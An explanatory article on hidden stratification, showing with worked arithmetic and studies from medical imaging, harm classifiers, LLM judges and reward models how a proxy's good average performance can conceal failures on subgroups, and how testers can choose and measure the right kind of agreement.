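# Hidden stratification: how a proxy can be valid on average and fail on subgroups

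## What hidden stratification is and how an average conceals it

Hidden stratification occurs when a population contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model or measurement performs differently from its average. Researchers named the problem in medical imaging, where a system that detects a disease well across a whole test set can still miss most cases of one variant. The problem also affects the filters that online platforms use to find harmful messages and the language models that developers use to grade other language models' output. People who rely on such systems often know only the overall success rate on a test set, which can stay high while the system fails on one language or one kind of patient.

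All these systems are proxies. A proxy is a measurable signal that someone uses in place of a target, the thing they care about but cannot practically measure every time. To check whether the proxy tracks the target, a tester needs reference labels, which are the best available measurements of the target for a sample of cases, usually human or expert judgements. In medicine, *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) calls the proxy the "index test", the target the "target condition" and the reference labels the "reference standard", and keeps "gold standard" for an error-free reference.

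Some programs read dental X-rays for apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. The program's reading is the proxy and the disease is the target. For the reference label, researchers have mostly asked dentists to read the same X-ray. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) covers 44 studies, and in 34 of them the label was either a reading of the same image or of unknown origin. One commercial platform caught 92.3% of cases when the reference was a reading of the same image, and 47.9% when it was a CT scan that readers assessed blind. The two evaluations may have differed in other ways, but a lower figure against CT is expected, because X-rays do not show every lesion and a program and a dentist looking at the same X-ray can agree and both be wrong.

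*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) provides an example from safety. The proxy is a judge, a language model that scores other models' responses in place of a human, and the reference labels are the scores that two human evaluators gave to 300 responses in ten languages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the humans was 0.872 overall and 0.726 in Bengali. The Bengali figure is the average of 0.613 with one evaluator and 0.838 with the other, and it is based on only 30 responses. Some of the judge's apparent weakness in Bengali may therefore be due to the reference labels or to luck.

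Common measures of success track different things. Suppose a classifier sorts messages into harmful and harmless. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful messages that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, which depends heavily on how common harm is. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of about 95% when half of all messages are harmful, and about 15% when one in a hundred is. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when harm is rare. Google's teaching material for developers gives the example of a model that never flags anything, which is 99% accurate if only 1% of cases are positive.

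Most classifiers produce a score, and an operator picks the threshold above which a message is flagged. AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on that threshold. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the reference label is a grade, such as a human rating from one to five, testers often use correlation instead, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together.

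### The arithmetic

Cohen and colleagues warn that diagnostic accuracy "is not a fixed property of a test", because it varies between settings and groups of patients. One overall figure can hide large variation, as an invented example shows. A platform receives 9,000 messages in a majority language and 1,000 in a minority language, and a tenth of the messages in each language are harmful. Its classifier catches 855 of the 900 harmful messages in the majority language and 40 of the 100 in the minority language.

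| Language | Messages | Harmful | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Minority | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Both | 10,000 | 1,000 | 895 | 89.5% |

An overall rate is the average of the subgroup rates, weighted by each subgroup's share. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sensitivities and w₁ and w₂ the shares, the overall sensitivity is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, which here is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. Anyone who reads only the bottom row will conclude that the classifier catches about nine harmful messages in ten, even though it catches only four in ten in the minority language.

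A group's weight in the overall sensitivity is its share of the harmful messages. For the false-positive rate, it is the group's share of the harmless messages, and for precision, its share of the flagged ones. In the example, the minority language's weight is a tenth for both sensitivity and the false-positive rate because harm is equally common in the two languages. If only 20 of its 1,000 messages were harmful, its weight in the overall sensitivity would be 20 in 920, or about 2%, even though it would still make up a tenth of the traffic. AUC and correlation are not weighted averages of the group values alone, because both also compare examples from different groups.

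The total of 895 could consist of anything from 795 catches in the majority language and all 100 in the minority language to 895 and none. The second split is possible because the classifier misses 105 harmful messages and the minority language has only 100. Overall sensitivity guarantees some catches in a subgroup only when the subgroup's share of the positives is larger than the overall miss rate, so even a classifier with 99% sensitivity might catch nothing from a group that supplies 1% of the harmful messages. In worse cases, such as Simpson's reversal, a relation in the pooled data is reversed within the subgroups. An overall rate can also change because the mix of users has changed, even if the classifier has not.

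An average also counts every miss equally, however much harm it does. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, who helped name the problem, imagine a doctor and an AI system that each detect 95% of cancers. One rare, aggressive subtype makes up 5% of cases, and any delay in treating it drastically shortens the patient's life. The doctor has trained to spot that subtype and makes mistakes on slow-growing tumours, where a short delay does little harm. The AI system learned "cancer" as a single category and has seen few examples of the aggressive subtype. The 5% of cancers it misses could include every aggressive case, yet a regulator comparing only the overall detection rates would see no difference between the system and the doctor.

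### Where the term comes from, and which subgroups are at risk

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon trace the phrase to genetics, where population stratification means that a population contains subgroups that differ in how common both a gene variant and a disease are. If a study draws its patients and healthy controls from those subgroups in different proportions, the variant may look like a cause of the disease when it only marks membership of a subgroup, as the reporting guideline *STrengthening the REporting of Genetic Association Studies (STREGA)* explains. In medical AI, the term still refers to unnoticed subgroups, but the concern is no longer with causes of disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) applied the term to image datasets whose labels are coarser than the variation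 in the images. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, which look different, and a model may learn one type better than the other. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues published a fuller version under the same title in 2020.

The paper links poor performance on a subgroup to four conditions, which often occur together: few examples, unreliable labels, subtle distinguishing features, and spurious correlates (features that accompany the target without causing it).

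Rarity matters because ordinary training minimises the average error, and a small subgroup contributes little to that average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested this by training a model on CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs in 20 broad classes of five subclasses each, using only the broad classes as labels. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training set, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on marine mammals as a whole and by 14 on dolphins.

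Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, construct a family of datasets in which a rare subgroup has share α. They prove that, as α approaches zero, the worst subgroup's accuracy under standard training falls towards zero at least as fast as α. Training that minimises the worst subgroup's loss keeps that accuracy close to 100% on the same data, but it requires knowing which subgroup each example belongs to. They distinguish this kind of failure from inherent hardness, where a subgroup resembles the wrong class so closely that no model can do well on it. Subgroup labels can help correct failures caused by imbalance, but they can only reveal inherent hardness.

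Unreliable labels in one subgroup can make a model less accurate, and how far the effect extends to other subgroups depends on whether the model can tell the subgroup apart. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms from three makes of scanner. Fujifilm machines produced 2.7% of the images. The researchers switched the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the Fujifilm patients in one of the two denser tissue categories. Sensitivity fell from 0.923 to 0.750 on Fujifilm images, but only from 0.915 to 0.914 on images from Hologic, which made up 89% of the dataset. If the test images had the same mix of scanners as the whole dataset, overall sensitivity would have dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, which most people would attribute to noise.

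A model can recognise a scanner's make perfectly, but no model could distinguish a random third of the images from the rest. When Stanley and colleagues put the same kind of error into such a random third, sensitivity hardly changed in any group, as long as they set the decision threshold with correct labels. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report a similar pattern across eleven pairings of a medical dataset with a patient attribute such as age or sex. They mislabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group, and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where a model could identify the group only weakly. Both teams tested against the original labels. A tester whose reference labels contain the same errors as the training labels could miss the failure.

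The effect of subtlety is harder to isolate in an experiment, because researchers can't vary how subtle a fracture is. But a result from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggests that it matters. Their model for finding abnormalities in limb X-rays detected implanted metal more reliably than fractures, even though metal was rarer and less accurately labeled. Metal appears bright and sharp-edged on an X-ray, while a fracture may not.

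A spurious correlate gives a model a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a drain, and a model can score well partly by detecting it. The model then does worse on patients without a drain (an AUC of 0.77, against 0.94 for those with one), who are untreated and in danger. Drains are also easy to see, and most of the positive cases in that dataset had one, so the shortcut may not account for the whole gap. Of the four conditions, the team manipulated only rarity and label quality directly, and the evidence for the other two comes from comparisons like this one.

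### Unreported, unlabelled or not yet conceived of

How a tester should handle a subgroup depends on how much is already known about it. In the easiest case, the subgroup labels exist but nobody has published results for each subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point to a well-known skin cancer dataset with labels for more than 2,000 diagnostic subclasses, whose creators reported results only for the top-level categories. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review of AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 19% of devices came with information on age subgroups and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity. Some of those manufacturers may never have collected the data. For those that did, the remedy is to compute and publish the rates for each subgroup,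 though many small subgroups will have too few test cases for a reliable figure.

A subgroup may also be familiar to experts but unlabelled in the data. Radiologists know that some fractures are subtle, but a dataset may record only "fracture". Privacy rules and cost limit what hospitals collect, and the attributes they do collect may be the wrong ones. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the most readily available information. Someone then has to label examples by subgroup, but labelling the test set is enough to measure the problem and is far less work than relabelling the training data.

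The hardest subgroups to find are those that nobody has thought of. A radiologist discovered the problem with chest drains only by looking through the model's errors and noticing that collapsed lungs without drains were repeatedly missed. This kind of search is still needed when a dataset has a long list of recorded attributes. Bissoto and colleagues took a chest X-ray dataset with more than 80 annotated factors and used an algorithm to sort the test images into 15 groups. Two of the groups had similar profiles on those factors, yet the model's sensitivity to an enlarged heart was 39% in one and 15% in the other. The cause of this gap is uncertain, as is its size, because the 39% figure has a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

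Validation therefore starts with deciding what kind of agreement between the proxy and the reference label matters for the intended use. The tester then lists and labels the subgroups that experts can name, measures the proxy on each, and searches for subgroups that no one has named. Next, the tester checks on fresh data that any failure isn't just due to chance or bad reference labels. Finally, the worst subgroup must meet a pass mark, which the tester should set before seeing the results.

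## Deciding which agreement to measure: pooled or within groups

Suppose a harm classifier scores three messages from each of two forums, and human reviewers rate how harmful each message is. In the first forum the pairs of score and harm are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). In the second they are (6, 8), (7, 7) and (8, 6). Across all six messages the correlation between score and harm is about 0.81, which most testers would call good. Within each forum it is −1, because the classifier ranks the messages in reverse order of harm. The pooled correlation is high only because both scores and harm are higher in the second forum.

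Both figures are correct, but they matter for different uses. A platform deciding which forum needs more moderators can rely on the score. A moderator looking for the worst message in one forum would do better to start with the lowest-scoring message. The tester therefore has to choose between pooled agreement, computed over all examples, and within-group agreement, computed among examples from the same group.

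### Splitting agreement into two parts

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. Write S for the proxy's score, R for the reference label, G for the group and E for an average. Then

Cov(S, R) = E[SR] − E[S]E[R].

The average of SR over all examples equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. Within one group, the definition of covariance gives E[SR | G] = Cov(S, R | G) + E[S | G]E[R | G]. Substituting this into the first equation produces

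Cov(S, R) = E[Cov(S, R | G)] + E[E[S | G]E[R | G]] − E[S]E[R].

The last two terms together are the covariance of the group averages, so

Cov(S, R) = Cov(E[S | G], E[R | G]) + E[Cov(S, R | G)].

The law of total covariance splits the pooled covariance between scores S and labels R into a between-group term and a within-group term, where G is the group. The between-group term, Cov(E[S | G], E[R | G]), is large when groups with high average scores also have high average labels. The within-group term, E[Cov(S, R | G)], is large when higher-scoring examples in a group tend to have higher labels.

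In the forum example, score and harm both average 2 in one forum and 7 in the other. These averages are each 2.5 from the overall average of 4.5, so the between-group covariance is 2.5² = 6.25. The covariance within each forum is −0.67, which makes the total covariance 5.58. The variance of each quantity splits the same way, into 6.25 + 0.67 = 6.92, so the pooled correlation is 5.58 / 6.92 = 0.81.

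For correlations, let b be the share of a quantity's variance that lies between groups. Then

r = r_between × √(b_S b_R) + r_within × √((1 − b_S)(1 − b_R)).

In the example, b is 0.904 for both score and harm, so r = 0.904 × 1 + 0.096 × (−1) ≈ 0.81, as before. The more the groups differ, the less the ranking within them affects the pooled figure.

The within-group term is an average over groups, so it can be positive even when one group's covariance is negative. A tester who switches from pooled to within-group agreement can still miss a failing subgroup unless they also report results for each group. AUC splits in a similar way.

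### Simpson's reversal and when it can occur

The forum example is a Simpson's reversal, because the pooled relation reverses within each group. The best-known medical case compares two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a keyhole procedure called percutaneous nephrolithotomy. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) reproduces the numbers of successful operations.

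| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81/87 (93%) | 234/270 (87%) |
| Large | 192/263 (73%) | 55/80 (69%) |
| All | 273/350 (78%) | 289/350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery on both small and large stones, but worse overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and they made up 75% of the open operations but only 23% of the keyhole ones. The two overall success rates therefore weight small and large stones very differently.

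A reversal like this requires the grouping variable to be related to the treatment, because otherwise the subgroups would have the same weights in both treatments' overall rates. The subgroup rates must also overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) explains that an overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest subgroup rates, so a treatment whose worst subgroup beats its rival's best subgroup must also win overall. Here open surgery's 73% on large stones is below the keyhole procedure's 87% on small ones, so a reversal is possible. Nickerson and Brown add that the grouping variable must make a bigger difference to the outcome than the treatment appears to. Small stones had a success rate 16 percentage points higher than large ones, while the treatments differed by 5 points overall.

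These conditions rarely coincide by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. But real data are not randomly generated, and a researcher can divide them in many ways.

If a tester compares the sensitivities of two proxies on the same test set, pooling the groups cannot reverse a result that holds in every group. Each group is weighted by its share of the harmful messages, which is the same for both proxies. So if proxy A catches a larger share of them than proxy B in every group, it also catches a larger share overall. The same is true of false-positive rates and accuracy.

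This protection disappears when the proxies are tested on different data, as when two vendors each publish a sensitivity measured on their own test set. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of known cases who died was higher in Italy than in China, yet within every age group it was higher in China. This can happen only if the mix of ages among cases differed between the two countries. Two vendors' test sets can differ just as much in their mix of languages or attack styles.

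Even on a shared test set, the ranking of proxies by precision can reverse between pooled and within-group results. In this invented example, each fraction is the share of a proxy's flagged messages that were harmful.

| Language | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10/10 (100%) | 81/90 (90%) |
| Minority | 45/90 (50%) | 4/10 (40%) |
| Both | 55/100 (55%) | 85/100 (85%) |

Proxy A has the higher precision in each language but by far the lower precision overall, because each proxy's overall precision weights the languages by how many items that proxy flags in each. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces a related mismatch, between averages over single examples and totals for a whole dataset, to the same feature of precision. Precision's denominator depends on the model's own output, while accuracy's is always the number of examples.

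Precision can't settle which proxy is better, whether it is pooled or measured within each language. If the test set contains 90 harmful messages in the majority language and 50 in the minority language, proxy A catches 10 of the 90 and 45 of the 50, while proxy B catches 81 of the 90 and 4 of the 50. Each proxy misses about nine in ten harmful messages in one of the languages, which is visible only in the sensitivities for each language.

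### Choosing one response to a prompt

Developers often use best-of-n selection, in which they generate several responses to a prompt, have a judge score them and keep the one with the highest score. Each prompt is its own group, because the selection compares only responses to the same prompt.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses. Each prompt had four responses from Meta's Llama models, none of them deliberately bad. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference labels that came with the data. The pooled correlation was 0.47. It fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and labels, which left only the differences between responses to the same prompt.

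To measure how useful the judge was for selection, Landesberg used recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves. If a random pick has an average quality of 0.70, the best pick 0.80 and the judge's pick 0.72, recovery is 20%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from random choice.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference labels. In the formula above, those shares give the within-prompt correlation a weight of only about 0.22, so it contributes roughly 0.06 to the pooled correlation of 0.47. If everything else stayed the same, a judge that exactly reversed the correct ranking of responses to every prompt would still have a pooled correlation of about 0.19.

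The pooled figure can also rise without the choices improving. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores to fit the reference labels better, without changing the order of the scores. Pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly moved. Adding deliberately bad responses to the original test raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the similar responses.

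Some of GPT-5's weakness came from how it used the scale. It gave only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. When the top scores tie, the choice between them is random. Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both responses in 7,000 pairs and asked which was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are inflated because 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad response. But among the pairs that had tied only because of the scores, GPT-5 now nearly always made a choice, and 78.5% of those choices were right.

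However, pairwise judging does not reliably fix the problem. In a stricter test with four responses per prompt, which accounted for the number of tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

Pooled correlation was more useful than within-prompt correlation for deciding which judge to use. Landesberg ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, and pooled correlation (from 0.31 to 0.87) ranked them in the same order as recovery (from 18.6% to 69.4%). Within-prompt correlation would have swapped two of them. The pooled figure exaggerated how well a judge could select, but it still identified the best judge in this sample. Five judges are too few to establish a general rule.

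The main test also mixed responses from two models, one of which was given two different sets of instructions. Developers more often sample repeatedly from a single model with fixed instructions. In a pilot that sampled this way, the pooled correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%, though the exact recovery figure is unreliable because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

### Choosing from a pool of many prompts

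Testers should not always strip out the differences between prompts, despite what Landesberg's results might suggest. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that doing so is a mistake when developers select training data. They studied reward models, which developers train to score outputs as people would. Suppose a developer has responses to many prompts and wants to keep the best 30% overall, so that each response competes with responses to other prompts. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change how those responses rank against each other, but it may move all of them into the selected set.

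Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83. Selecting the 30% of responses with the highest scores gave an average between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model. The researchers then subtracted from each response's score the model's average score for twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop removed about three quarters of that model's advantage over random selection. For two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the average fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

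Some prompts have better responses than others, and the raw scores partly reflect that. After the subtraction, the best of four poor responses can displace the third best of four good ones. The responses that entered the selected set had average ratings between 2.65 and 2.92, and the ones they replaced had averages between 3.15 and 3.31.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found similar evidence when they trained reward models that differed only in what they learned about each prompt's average rating: the correct average, another prompt's average or nothing. Among the larger models, those that learned nothing about the averages were the best at ranking responses to the same prompt. They put 76.1% of pairs in the right order, compared with 75.3% for the models trained on correct averages. But the responses they selected from the pool had ratings 0.118 points lower than those selected by the models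 trained on correct averages. A tester who looked only at within-prompt accuracy would therefore have chosen the worse model for selecting from the pool.

The between-prompt part of a score is useful only if the target also differs between prompts. In HelpSteer, 26% of the variance in human ratings lies between prompts. In its successor, HelpSteer2, almost none does, yet 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores still lies between prompts, so those score differences can't reflect differences in average rating. The benefit for the trained model is also unproven, since a preliminary test found no difference between language models trained on the two kinds of selected data. Selecting by raw score also changes the mix of prompts in the training data. If responses in one language tend to score lower, fewer of them will be selected.

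The level of agreement to measure therefore depends on the decision that the proxy serves.

| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of several responses to one prompt | Within-prompt agreement and recovery |
| Keep the top 30% of responses to many prompts | Average quality of the selected set |
| Compare two language models overall | Agreement on each model's average quality |
| Block messages above one threshold in all languages | Sensitivity and false-positive rate in each language at that threshold |

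When the same threshold applies to every group, neither pooled nor within-group correlation is enough. A guard (a model that judges whether messages are safe and can block them) might rank the messages within each language perfectly but give every message in one language a harm score two points too low. Its within-language correlations would be high, but it would let through harmful messages in that language that it would have blocked in another.

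### When the better model is worse on part of the data

The same problem arises when choosing between models. A hospital choosing a program to read chest X-rays may compare the candidates' accuracy at the hospitals whose data the developers used. That accuracy is a proxy for accuracy on the hospital's own patients, and the correlation that matters is now across models. Benchmarks have made this proxy look dependable. Models that do better on data like their training data usually also do better in a new setting, a pattern called "accuracy on the line".

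Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the new data where the pattern reverses. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded each model's accuracy in the original setting and whether it classified each example from the new setting correctly. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a chosen size that makes the correlation across models between original accuracy and subset accuracy as low as possible. Because there are far too many subsets to try them all, the algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation, with a penalty when they don't add up to the chosen size.

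This table gives the largest subset that the team reported for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| New data | All examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
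| Wildlife camera pictures | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The models classified chest X-rays by whether they showed any abnormal finding. They were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, from a hospital outside those four. Across models, the correlation between original and new accuracy was 0.86 on the whole new set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. A separate table in the paper gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, so the direction of the reversal is clear but its strength is uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, including the heart) and on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But their figures for pleural conditions describe only the makeup of the subset. One category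 of these conditions appears in 68% of its images, compared with 61% of all the new images. This modest excess suggests a connection but doesn't establish that better models do worse on these patients as a group.

An optimiser told to find a negative correlation might find one in any large dataset, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20% and reported correlations for the remaining 20%. The reversals persisted in the held-out models and, more weakly, when the models used for selection and testing came from different architecture families. Random subsets of the X-rays kept a positive correlation, so shrinking the data does not produce a reversal by itself. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few unusual models, gave similar results. Subsets chosen independently at different sizes also overlapped more than chance would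 predict.

The team also checked whether OODSelect merely collects difficult examples. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples usually had correlations near zero, though some were moderately negative. General difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but labelling errors remain a possible one. When a reference label is wrong, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong, so weaker models can appear to do better.

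Testing on new models also doesn't test the subset on new patients, because the same X-rays are used to select the subset and to make the final measurement. A hospital can't tell whether its next patient belongs to the subset unless someone can describe what its members have in common. The researchers used language and vision models to write such descriptions for three of the image datasets, but the results were inconsistent. The reversals also did not appear in vision-language models not trained for these tasks, whose correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This result is hard to interpret because those models may have seen the public datasets before.

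The experiment gives good evidence that a strong overall correlation can hide reversals, but much weaker evidence about how many patients they affect. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis (2026) in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model that was best on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. But a correlation of −0.3 across hundreds of models is a weak tendency, and it doesn't imply that the best model comes last. Accuracy on a subset is also an average, so a subset of 55,000 X-rays can contain many that every model reads correctly, which contribute nothing to the reversal, and a smaller number on which better models fail.

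### Which variables to condition on

Conditioning on a variable means comparing only examples that share its value, such as comparing treatments among patients with large stones. Describing how well a proxy works for a group doesn't require a theory of causes. For example, people who write in Bengali need to know a guard's sensitivity in Bengali, whatever the reason for it. A tester does need to consider causes to explain why two figures differ, or to determine whether switching from one option to another would improve the outcome.

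Stone size is a confounder, a variable that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Comparing the treatments fairly means comparing them within each size. To get a single figure for each treatment, a researcher can average its success rates for small and large stones, using the same weights for both treatments. Small stones made up 51% of all 700 cases, so the weights are 51% and 49%. With these weights, open surgery succeeds in 83% of cases and the keyhole procedure in 78%, which reverses their order in the raw totals. This calculation assumes that no other confounder remains, such as the patient's general health.

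Conditioning on a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect, can hide that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of birth control pills, which promote blood clots directly but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. Comparing only women with the same pregnancy status would leave out the pill's effect through pregnancy. The same problem could arise with a guard that translates every message into English before judging it. If bad translations cause the guard to miss harmful messages in one language, a tester who compares languages only among well-translated messages will exclude the failures that users experience.

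A tester can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator using data alone, because both can produce the same table of numbers. The tester has to know or assume which variable influences which. Under the back-door criterion, a standard rule, a set of variables is suitable to adjust for when estimating the effect of X on Y if none of them is an effect of X and together they block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Stone size meets both requirements if it is the only thing that influences both treatment and outcome.

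Conditioning on a common effect of two unrelated variables can make them correlated. Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 1,000 messages and users report 200, independently of the flags, so 40 messages are both flagged and reported. The platform keeps records only of the 360 messages that were flagged, reported or both. A tester who uses the reports as reference labels will find that users reported 20% of the flagged messages in these records and 100% of the unflagged ones. The classifier appears to do worse than chance, although across all 1,000 messages its flags carry no information about reports. Splitting the records by language would repeat the error within each language. The tester needs a random sample of all the messages, including those neither flagged nor reported.

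## Listing and labelling subgroups in advance, with examples from medical imaging

Most test sets lack the labels needed to measure a proxy on each subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried two ways of having people add them. In schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test set with them. In error auditing, an expert reviews the model's mistakes, forms a hypothesis about what they have in common, and labels the test set to check it.

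### Schema completion

A schema is the set of labels that a dataset uses, such as "fracture" and "no fracture". To complete it, someone who knows the subject lists the kinds of case each label covers, defines each kind clearly enough for labellers to apply, and labels every case in the test set by kind. The tester then computes the proxy's sensitivity or AUC for each kind.

Because the list is written before anyone sees the results, nobody can choose subgroups to make the model look good. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that a professional body could draw up one list for a whole field, so that all manufacturers would report on the same subgroups. The main drawback is the expert time required, which rises quickly as properties are added, since ten yes-or-no properties define 1,024 combinations. Schema completion also can't reveal a failure on a subgroup that the list's author left out.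 Even a good list can go out of date, for instance when a new treatment leaves unfamiliar marks on X-rays.

The team's first medical example was a program that finds hip fractures on pelvic X-rays, with an overall AUC of 0.994. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled 643 fractures by location and appearance. The program detected 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, going by these rates, about seven of the twelve misses.

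Both differences in sensitivity were statistically significant, but the differences in AUC were not. The counts are also small, and four misses among 38 subtle fractures are compatible with a true sensitivity from about 76% to 96%. "Subtle" is a slightly circular label, because a radiologist gives it to fractures that are hard to see. The lower sensitivity is therefore less surprising, but it is just as important, because these are the fractures on which a doctor most needs help.

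The second example used MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. "Abnormal" covers fractures, implanted metal and degenerative joint disease, among other things. A model trained on those two labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 on X-rays with metal hardware and 0.76 on those with degenerative disease. Degenerative disease was the most common of these three subgroups, at 43% prevalence compared with 11% for metal, so rarity can't explain the result. Poor labels probably contributed. Radiologists had produced the original labels during their normal work, and had marked only 60% of the X-rays with degenerative disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of those with fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that make no difference to the patient's care.

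The team thinks this failure is unlikely to harm anyone because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to its importance, which someone who understands the disease has to judge separately.

Any division of a test set will produce some differences in accuracy by chance. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, the model's accuracy on some subclasses was more than 30 percentage points lower than on the broad class. To check how much of the variation was due to chance, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subclass labels at random within each broad class. The variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance could account for only about a third of the original variance.

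### Error auditing and the chest drains

An auditor starts by collecting the model's false alarms and misses. They look for a feature that turns up unexpectedly often among these errors, then label it in the cases the model got right as well as the ones it got wrong. Without the correct cases, the auditor can't tell whether the feature is more common among the errors or just as common elsewhere.

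Error auditing takes less labelling than schema completion, because the auditor labels only features that look suspicious, and it can turn up subgroups that no one would have listed in advance. But it depends on what one person notices, and rare subgroups are easy to miss. Suppose a model misses 105 of 1,000 patients with a disease, including all five who have a rare variant. An auditor who reads 20 of the missed cases can expect to see the variant about once, which is not enough to suggest a pattern.

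An audit of this kind revealed the chest drain failure. After a radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain, Oakden-Rayner labelled the test set for drains and found that 80% of the collapsed lungs had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall but only 0.77 for patients without a drain. Its precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that even at a threshold so low that the model wrongly flagged half of the X-rays that showed no collapse, it missed 15% of the undrained cases, compared with 1% of the drained ones.

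Of the three medical results, this is the dangerous one, because an alert adds nothing for a patient doctors are already treating. A hospital would buy the program to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed, so the relevant AUC is 0.77. Checking that the test set was representative would not have exposed the problem, because most patients with a collapsed lung in the hospital's records did have a drain.

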